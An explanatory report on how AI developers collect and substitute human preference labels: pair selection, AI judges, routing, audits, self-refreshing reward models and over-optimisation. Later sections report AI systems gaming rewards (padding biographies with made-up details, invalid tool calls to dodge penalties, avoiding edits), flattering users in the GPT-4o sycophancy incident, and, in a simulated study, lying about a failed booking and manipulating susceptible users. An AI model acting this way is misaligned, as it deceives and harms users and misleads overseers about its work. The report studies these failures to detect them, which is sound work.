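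A later method, DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation), changes how the policy trains instead of picking from a set of finished answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to DPO for kinds of comparison that past labels have barely covered:

bonus = γ × √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

The vector ψ describes how the two answers differ, the matrix V accumulates the differences from past comparisons, and γ sets the size of the bonus. In the simplest case, where the answers in every past comparison differed in the same way, the bonus for another such comparison falls to half its initial size after three comparisons and to a tenth after 99. A completely new kind of difference still gets the full bonus.

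Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three equal rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters. On new prompts similar to the training ones, DEPO finished with a win rate of 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO. On a broader set of prompts, DEPO reached 92.8% and DPO 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels DEPO saved, but their results allow a rough estimate. After two rounds, DEPO was still behind DPO's final scores. If it improved steadily during the third, it would have matched them after about 2.7 rounds on the first set and 2.5 on the second, which means DPO needed only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as many labels.

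Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing pairs in online DPO. Their method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. It rarely beat random selection and sometimes did much worse. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, for instance, a small Qwen model trained to avoid harmful answers reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with chosen ones. Selection did keep some runs of the smallest Gemma model from collapsing. Oh and colleagues suggest the current policy's answers are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

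They tested only one selection method, on models of up to seven billion parameters. That method also took its reward estimates from the policy itself, whereas Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model and couldn't get competitive results without one. The negative result therefore doesn't contradict the tenfold gain, but it shows that choosing pairs doesn't guarantee a saving. A company can cheaply test whether a new method helps by choosing half of its next batch at random and half with that method, training a model on each half, and comparing the two models.

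### Extra computing and impatient training

The new method generates 32 answers for each label, but it can still generate fewer answers in total if it needs far fewer labels. Offline training in the same experiment used about four answers per label, two for the comparison and two for training the policy. By this count, reaching the same performance took 800,000 answers with offline training and 640,000 with the new method. The totals would be equal if the new method needed one-eighth as many labels. If it needed half as many, it would have to generate four times as many answers as offline training. That may still be worthwhile when each label takes several minutes of an expert's time.

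Selection can also be slow. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, it lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them from 9 seconds to 181. The delay hardly matters if labels take a day to arrive, but it matters a lot if raters are waiting for the next question.

Waiting is the more serious problem for a method that updates after every 64 labels. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes 313 consecutive batches. If a labelling vendor takes a day to return each batch, the run lasts more than ten months. A company could instead keep 64 raters on standby. If they took five minutes over each comparison and each update took one minute, the run would last about 31 working hours, though a single slow rater could delay everyone else. Offline training needs ten times as many labels, but any number of raters can work on them at once.

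Larger batches would reduce the wait. The periodic version in the same experiment updated after every 25,600 choices and saved fewer labels, but Asghari and colleagues didn't report results for sizes in between. Testing batches of 1,000 would be useful, since 20 batches of that size would suit how most vendors work.

The chosen questions may also take longer to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative comparisons can be hard for people to judge. If they take twice as long as random ones, a tenfold saving in labels becomes a fivefold saving in paid time. The simulator did not account for differences in difficulty between comparisons.

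*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes paid raters from the users of a product, who can respond quickly and for free but need good answers. A paid rater can compare two bad answers if the result is informative, but a product that asks its users to compare answers has to make sure both are worth reading. The variance rule doesn't account for quality, so it is better suited to paid raters.

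A company should choose some comparisons at random whichever method it uses. All 100 heads use the same internal representation, so if that representation doesn't distinguish a real citation from an invented one, the heads' predictions will agree and the method will never select a pair because of that difference. Test labels also have to come from a random sample, because results on unusually uncertain pairs don't measure how good the policy's typical answers are.

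A company can save only so much by reducing its training labels. In the rough monthly estimate, 4,600 of the nearly 24,000 labels weren't for training. Cutting the training labels tenfold would bring the total down to about 6,500, and cutting them 1,000-fold would still leave about 4,600.

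## Replacing human judgments with model judgments

Even if a company chooses better questions, people still do all the labelling. The company can also use a model to make some of the judgments. A reward model uses labels people have already given to predict how they would judge new answers, while an AI judge supplies the labels itself.

Every company that trains with a reward model makes the first substitution, often on a huge scale. In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues ran roughly 10,000 training steps with 128 prompts per step and four answers per prompt, or about 5 million answers. One of three reward models (for hearts, helpfulness or safety) scored each answer, and no human labelled any of them. At a minute per answer, a human rater would have needed more than 40 years of full-time work.

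Those 5 million scores added no new information about what people want, though, and they repeated any errors the reward models had learned. When a reward model becomes stale, the company needs new labels, which an AI judge can provide much more cheaply than a human rater. Whether it can replace the rater depends on how often it is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### An early comparison of AI and human labels

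Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested the second substitution directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team ran the experiments at Google in 2023 with PaLM 2, a family of language models that Google has long since replaced. They started from public collections of human-labelled comparisons, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful answers and harmless answers, and had the largest PaLM 2 model in the study label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model.

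The researchers gave the judge instructions, the text and the two answers, and for two of the three tasks asked it to reason before choosing. They recorded the probability the judge gave each choice, so a label could be "60% for the first answer" rather than just "the first answer". They also asked about every pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order, and averaged the results. This matters because judges tend to favour one position. The large model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%.

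People then judged the trained models' answers.

| Outcome | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answer rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

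When the summariser trained on AI labels was compared directly with the one trained on human labels, each won half the time. AI labels were therefore about as good as human ones for these tasks, and better for harmlessness. Correcting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain in summarisation with both kinds of label.

Lee and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with people on 78% of summaries, while people agreed with one another on 73–77%. This comparison unfairly favours the judge, because the team tested it only on pairs where the rater had been highly confident, while the range for people covers the whole dataset. On the other two tasks, which had no such filter, the judge reached 69% and 72% agreement with its best prompts.

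The cost estimate is simple enough to check. Each request had about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and the judge saw every pair twice. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in September 2023, that comes to

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) ≈ $0.06

The team estimated that a human label would cost $0.67, about 11 times as much as a model label. They based this on the price of Google's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words, and the 304 words a rater would have to read. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work or training the raters, and a company drawing up a budget would need current prices.

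A variant of the method omits the reward model. During training, the judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the new answer receives the average weighted by those probabilities. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way to those from a model trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helps partly because there is no reward model to become stale. That would be an advantage in a continuous loop, but the judge would have to score every training answer, or 5 million answers in a run like Meta's.

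### Where AI judges match raters and where they fail

Training on AI labels can make people prefer a model's answers even as the answers get worse. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at Tencent on labels from ChatGPT. Its answers won more comparisons than before, but the share that people found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. ChatGPT's labels had favoured detail and an appealing style, and the model had become less accurate.

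The judge's labels matched human ones 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% of the time on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues fixed much of the problem by first checking each final answer against the known solution, then asking the judge to compare only the reasoning behind correct answers. This raised label accuracy to about 80% on both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. After retraining, satisfaction was 2.1 points higher than at the start. The test had 240 prompts, so the original fall amounts to about 11 answers and the later gain to about five. The accuracy figures are more reliable because people checked 500 pairs in each main category.

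Current models are far better at mathematics than the ChatGPT of 2024, so those numbers are out of date. Research from 2026 still finds that AI judges do best when the question is specific. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people and an AI judge decided whether answers contained a particular fault described in a rubric (a written list of criteria). The AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%).

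Vaguer questions produce worse results. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

| What the scores measured | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
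|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer contained invented material | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

On the first measure, which has checkable requirements, the judges came close to the human level. On the other two, they agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. They may have learned the same tendencies from similar training data.

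This also limits the usefulness of a panel of judges, because averaging their scores removes the errors peculiar to each judge but keeps the ones they share. In a related test on health advice, training the judges on human labels didn't solve the problem either. They used a wider range of scores, but their average correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that good model judges match or exceed the level of agreement between people, even on subjective questions. Mukherjee and colleagues worked in languages where judges may be weaker, and their five judges included the older GPT-4, so their results may understate how well a current judge would do on an English-language product.

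Part of the dispute is about what to compare the judge with. An average of several raters is less noisy than one rater, so it is easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared their judges with the average of three people, the correlation on the first measure rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which is higher than the 0.47 between two people. But when they held one rater out and compared both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two, the rater was closer to the average than the judges were.

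High overall agreement can also hide the failures a company most needs to find. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge that checked whether answers described something faithfully agreed with the human verdict in 102 of 105 cases. It had called every answer faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. A company should therefore check both how often the judge agrees with humans and how many of the human-labelled faults it catches.

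In a similar case, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the marks that three law examiners in Thailand and 26 AI judges gave in 15 essay-marking cases. In the 12 uncontested cases, all of them gave similar marks on average. In the other three, one examiner disagreed with the other two, and the AI judges didn't split the same way. Two judges' marks closely resembled one examiner's overall, but only because of the 12 uncontested cases.

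A model judge can rank models correctly and still mislead a company about how much its model has improved. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, the judge's scores correlated with human scores more closely than people's scores did with one another. But the judge scored the best models too high and the worst too low. Suppose people would give a company's old model a 6 and its new one a 7. The judge might give them a 5 and an 8, and the company would think it had gained three points when it had gained one.

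### Noisy people and biased judges

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise here means random errors, as when a tired rater misreads an answer, and bias means systematic errors, as when a judge consistently favours the longer answer.

Buying more labels reduces noise but not bias. Suppose people like two models equally, but an AI judge that favors long answers picks the wordier one 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the company couldn't tell which model was better. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about one point, and the company would wrongly conclude that the wordier model is better.

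The effect compounds in training, because a reward model that learns from biased labels picks up the bias, and the policy then learns to exploit it. Random labelling errors, by contrast, mostly cancel out, as they did when Meta trained on single raters' choices. Language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is one reason for caution in choosing a judge.

"Low bias" is only relative, since raters who follow the same guideline share its flaws. Even so, Lambert's practical advice seems sound. A small project should try AI labels first, and a large one will probably end up adding human labels. Lambert adds that companies widely regard human data as a competitive advantage, although no one has studied whether it gives finer control over a real product. Few companies need to train their own judge, because the leading models are already extensively trained to judge.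 The exception is a task that depends on private information, such as a company's refund policy.

### Sending the hard cases to people

If AI judges are reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones, a company can divide the labelling between AI and people. It has to work out which AI labels are likely to be wrong and send those comparisons to people, which is called routing. Simply pooling human and AI labels isn't enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting summariser did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

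*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without knowing the right answers. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then compares each label with the rewards the model gives the two answers. Suppose GPT-4o labelled answer A as better. If the reward model gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 0, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If A gets 0.9 and B gets 1.0, the label doesn't fit, and a person should check it. If A gets 0 and B gets 3, the method reverses the label without human review, on the assumption that GPT-4o made a mistake.

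The team trains the next reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that fit best, leaving out the doubtful AI labels in between. It counts each human label four times because there are few of them. The team repeats the process for several rounds on a quarter of the data, then uses the final reward model to label the whole collection.

Xu and colleagues report that this matches a fully human-labelled dataset with 6–7% of the human labels. On Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy with 6% of the labels (about 9,700), compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On summaries of Reddit posts, it reached 88.0% with 7% of the labels, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. Policies trained on the resulting labels also did better than policies trained on all the human labels. When an AI judge compared each policy with the starting model, the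 win rates were 58.1% versus 55.7% on Anthropic's data and 62.3% versus 60.2% on the Reddit summaries.

An accuracy of 89.6% is suspiciously high, because raters usually agree with one another only about three-quarters of the time. According to an appendix, nobody labelled anything for the experiment. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the existing collections, trained a reward model on all of them, and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the first collection and 20% of the second. They then treated the corrected labels as the truth in all the experiments.

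Each of the 9,700 labels therefore benefited from a model trained on all 161,000. A company starting with unlabelled data couldn't buy labels like that. It would have to ask people to judge the hardest comparisons, which are the ones they are most likely to disagree about. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the original labels were mixed up with the hard cases and would have spread from round to round, so they removed the errors. They argue that raters with less to do would make fewer mistakes, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

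The experiment does support a weaker claim: if the labels for the hard cases are accurate, routing improves accuracy far more than random selection, which gave only marginal gains. The human labels were also essential. In a version that started from labels by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's collection from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them raised it to 87.7%. It is unknown how small a share of human labels would be enough with real raters, so a company shouldn't plan on 6%.

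Routing can miss errors in the same way as choosing the most uncertain pairs. If GPT-4o always picks answers with an invented citation, the reward model will learn to do the same, and those comparisons will seem too easy to send to a person. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people some of the apparently easy comparisons, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. In the larger collection that is at most about 160 comparisons, which is enough to reveal a judge that gets the task wrong in general, but not a fault that affects one answer in fifty.

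### Auditing a judge with 500 human labels

Having raters check a random sample catches errors that routing misses, and it lets a company correct the judge's results as well as test them. Suppose an AI judge compares a new model with the old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new one 58% of the time. The company picks 500 of those prompts at random and asks raters to make the same comparisons. On these 500, the judge prefers the new model 57% of the time and the raters prefer it 52%.

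The judge has overstated the win rate by five points on the sample, so the company subtracts five points from the full result:

corrected win rate = 58% + (52% − 57%) = 53%

Statisticians call this a difference estimator. It works even when the judge is badly biased, provided the sample is random and doesn't consist of the hard cases that routing picks out.

Whether the 10,000 AI labels were worth having depends on how often the judge and the raters disagree on individual prompts, since the company could have ignored the labels and used the raters' 52%. The win rates alone aren't enough to work this out. The five-point gap means that the judge favoured the new model 25 more times than the raters did. It could have sided with the new model against the raters 38 times and with the old one 13 times, a disagreement rate of about 10%, or 75 and 50 times, a rate of 25%. At the higher rate the errors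 still mostly cancel out, but they make the correction much less certain.

The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/N + (q − b²)/n]

where p is the judge's win rate on all N prompts, q is the disagreement rate in the sample of n, and b is the average gap between the judge and the raters, here 0.05. The first part is the uncertainty in the judge's own win rate, which is tiny with 10,000 prompts. The second is the uncertainty in the correction. (The formula ignores the fact that the sample is part of the full set, which makes little difference.)

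| Disagreement between judge and raters | Margin of error | Human labels that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels not used | ±4.4 points | 500 |
| 10% | ±2.9 points | about 1,140 |
| 15% | ±3.5 points | about 780 |
| 20% | ±4.0 points | about 600 |
| 25% | ±4.5 points | about 480 |

With 10% disagreement, the AI labels more than double the value of the human labels. The corrected win rate is then 53%, give or take 2.9 points, which is just enough to conclude that the new model is better. The human labels alone were not enough to show this. With 25% disagreement, the AI labels add nothing and slightly widen the margin of error.

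Both cases are realistic. Disagreement was 13% in the *EUDAIMONIA* test, which used a specific rubric, and 31% on helpfulness in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, even with their best prompt. Using several raters per prompt, as for other test labels, would remove some of this disagreement.

A slightly cleverer estimator gets more out of a mediocre judge by giving it less weight:

estimate = raters' win rate + w × (judge's rate on all prompts − judge's rate on the sample)

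With w at 1, the calculation is the same as before and gives 53%. With w at one-half, the estimate is 52.5%. In the example with 25% disagreement, halving the weight makes the 500 human labels worth about 650. The gain is modest, but the AI labels cost little and no longer make the estimate worse.

Buying more AI labels hardly helps. With 10% disagreement, going from 10,000 AI labels to a million would shrink the margin only from 2.9 points to 2.7, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Without that sample, the company would have reported 58% with a margin of one point, when the true figure is probably five points lower.

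The correction applies only to the comparison that the raters checked. A judge that exaggerates the difference between good and bad models, like the one in *EuroExec*, might overstate this release's win rate by five points and the next one's by eight. The company therefore needs a new sample for each release whose win rate it wants to know accurately.

### Judges that refresh themselves

A reward model that could keep itself up to date would remove the need for most new labels. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. The reward model first ranks the policy's answers, and DPO trains the policy on those rankings. For each prompt, the method then pairs an answer from the updated policy with one from the earlier policy and trains the reward model on the assumption that the newer answer is better. It discards pairs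 in which the current reward model scores the older answer much higher, and mixes in some of the earlier rankings to preserve what the reward model learned earlier.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, with GPT-4 as the judge. Three rounds of ordinary DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where its score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. Its score on ordinary chat fell slightly, and its safety score ended where it began.

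The method assumes that newer answers are better, which is reasonable while the reward model is still a good guide. But if the policy has learned to earn reward with padding, the newer answers are worse, and the method labels the padding as an improvement. The discarding step doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same reward model, which scores padding highly, to choose which pairs to discard. Shi and colleagues warn that the models may over-optimise if the process continues indefinitely. Their main experiment updated the policy twice, and an extension ran the whole procedure once more, restarting both models from their original versions. Both models improved again, but this is a very short run compared with that of a product updated every month.

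Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, ran a longer loop and got a worse result. They studied image generators in which one network both draws pictures and scores how well they match the prompt. When they trained a generator on its own scores, the scores rose and the pictures still looked normal, but they matched their prompts less well, with a white truck, for example, becoming a van.

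Part of the trouble was that training changed the judge as well as the image generator. On a fixed set of good and bad pictures, the probability that the judge ranked a good picture above a bad one fell from 81% to 63%. Keeping the judge fixed prevented this, but the generator still learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its score on a test of how well pictures match their prompts fell by 7.6 points. The fixed judge's correlation with an outside panel of scoring models also fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed.

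Chen and Pan then retrained the judge every 2,000 steps on new pictures it had labelled itself, keeping it fixed between retrainings. Each retraining brought agreement with the panel back up for a while, but by less each time. Peak agreement fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Shi and colleagues used a separate reward model, worked with text and stopped early, while Chen and Pan used a judge that was part of the generator and ran five rounds. The panel in the image experiment also consisted of models trained to predict human preferences, so it is unclear exactly how far the judge had drifted from people. Still, a decline would be expected when no new information comes in. A judge that labels its own training data can apply what it has learned to new kinds of answer, but it has no way to detect its own errors.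 Other experiments fit this explanation. In the routing study, accuracy stayed near 75% without human labels, and Kongsilp's shopping assistant got worse after the first week when it judged its own attempts.

In the image experiment, Chen and Pan kept the internal judge but sent one picture in 16 to the outside panel, choosing those where the judge seemed to have drifted most. This worked better than having an external judge score every picture, with both generators and on both tests. The panel was made up of models, so the finding doesn't show that people could label so small a share and get the same benefit. It does suggest that a company could sensibly let its reward model update itself between batches of human labels, checking each new version on a few hundred human comparisons before training on its scores. The company shouldn't rely on the scores to reveal a problem, since in these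 experiments they kept rising as the pictures got worse.

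## How continuous training goes wrong, and which human checks catch it

When a policy trains for long enough against an imperfect reward model, its answers usually get better and then worse, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It happened with Chen and Pan's image generators, and it can happen in any loop that trains on predicted judgments, no matter who made the original judgments.

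### How far to trust a reward model

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human labels would be expensive, because people would have to judge answers from many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a policy against one of them, and scored the policy's answers with the large model.

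The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. For this method, the gain in true quality (the large model's score) followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain in quality is 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.0 at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It then falls to 0.75 at 9 and to zero at 16. With reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, so quality declines more gradually after the peak.

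Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline afterwards. A KL penalty didn't raise the peak and only limited how far the policy moved, much like ending training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer therefore still has to know when to stop training, which the reward model's score doesn't show.

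In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, and in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log M). The theory also implies that the safe KL divergence grows roughly as log M. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would double the safe KL divergence but raise the gain by only about 40%.

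All those comparisons were between answers from the starting policy, and a large reward model again replaced the raters. The result therefore doesn't cover a loop that labels new answers in every cycle. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, such a loop reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it.

A combined reward can hide a decline in one of its components. In one experiment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model was trained to write biographies using a reward with three components, including detail and correctness. Training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered the correctness score from 0.23 to 0.11, so the total still looked good. The model was padding its biographies with exact dates, award years and plausible made-up details. A rater who didn't look up the dates might well have preferred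 these biographies.

### Four failures in real products

Meta trained version 12 of its chatbot characters on feedback from paid raters, through a reward model. As scored by the reward model, the version's win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* concludes from this gap that version 12 had overfitted to the user conversations that the reward model's training data came from.

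The A/B test revealed the failure through a 2.9% drop in engagement depth, and a count of answers with emojis gave a clue to what had changed. Meta adjusted its rating guidelines and its mix of training data, and emoji use fell in later versions. But the rise in emojis had begun with version 11, one of the most successful releases, so emojis can't fully explain the drop. Meta also tracks how often features such as emojis and stock phrases appear in preferred and rejected answers, which can reveal an unwanted pattern before training reinforces it.

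Human comparisons might have caught the problem before any user saw it. Before launch, Meta had people compare new versions with their predecessors. People preferred the new version 50.2–52.5% of the time, but the reward models already overestimated this, at 53.6–57.6%. Meta describes these comparisons as a substitute for live tests before launch, and reports none for version 12. Just 300 comparisons would have measured version 12's win rate to within six points, which is enough to show that 70.7% was badly inflated.

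At Cursor, the fault was in the code that turned users' responses into rewards. The company used to discard any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. A valid attempt then averages −0.4, while a discarded one counts as 0. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples, though they don't explain how they noticed the problem.

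Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the formula, the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing, however rarely it edited. Monitoring showed the editing rate falling. The fall could have come from users making vaguer requests, so someone had to decide that it was a fault before the team changed the reward.

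The model in Meta's experiment with hearts learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When Han and colleagues trained on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight on hearts and to 2.8% with the larger one. In one conversation, the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who kept typing gibberish.

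The team found this by reading answers. The A/B test couldn't have shown it, because the test measured success in hearts, and hearts had gone up. Nor had the answers become longer, as they often do with reward hacking. Han and colleagues recommend limiting the weight on hearts, and they saw no obvious hacking with a smaller weight. But the model trained that way still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions, so the smaller weight reduced the fault without removing its cause. Rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness is a more promising idea, which they leave to future work.

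The failure that reached the most people was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty.

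According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless on their own can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings score them 0.2 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total until ratings make up about 22% of the weight. Two changes that each moved 12% of the weight to ratings would pass if tested separately, but with both in place the flattering answer would score higher.

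The new model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before release, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test liked the model, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Four employees told the New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the report reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected. According to The Decoder's summary, the team called the model too sycophantic, but OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

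OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder points out that the restored version had problems with sycophancy too. OpenAI's leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the Times report. So the update probably worsened an existing fault, which the rollback couldn't remove.

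OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results were good.

### Why more ratings wouldn't have helped

More user feedback can't expose a fault that users reward. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. After 100 ratings, the company might still doubt that most users prefer flattery, but after a million it would be sure, and so more confident in training the model to flatter.

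ChatGPT's users helped expose the problem, but more through a public backlash than through their ratings. Someone who objects that a chatbot has become absurdly flattering is judging its behaviour across many answers, and may have enjoyed several of them individually.

How much people reward flattery also depends on who they are and what the company asks them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade how far answers in three datasets of human comparisons sided with the user. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people chose the less agreeable one.

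| Who judged | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user is right. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena's unpaid visitors strongly favoured answers that agreed with users who were wrong, while the recruited annotators slightly favoured answers that disagreed. The collections contain different prompts and answers, so not all of the difference is due to the judges. Still, this is a good reason to have paid raters judge how a model responds to users who are wrong.

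*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Brief exchanges with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, so their ratings would not reliably show the harm.

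### Manipulating the users who are susceptible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user feedback could push a model toward manipulating and deceiving users. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played users and rated its answers, and the model was then trained on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

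Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when a user wanted encouragement. In another scenario, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users rated honest reports of the failure poorly, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy scenario susceptible, so that only those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and gave harmful advice only to them. This behaviour is very hard to find by random sampling, because a sample would include few susceptible users and perhaps none who were discussing anything dangerous.

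Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when 75% of the training examples were safety data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

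These users were simulated, and the team chose scenarios in which it expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how often this happens in real products. Paid raters are harder to exploit because the model normally knows nothing about the person judging its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters lose some of this protection when they chat with the model themselves, as Meta's and Anthropic's sometimes did.

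A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), found the same incentive among real users. It used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgments, or script personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than average.

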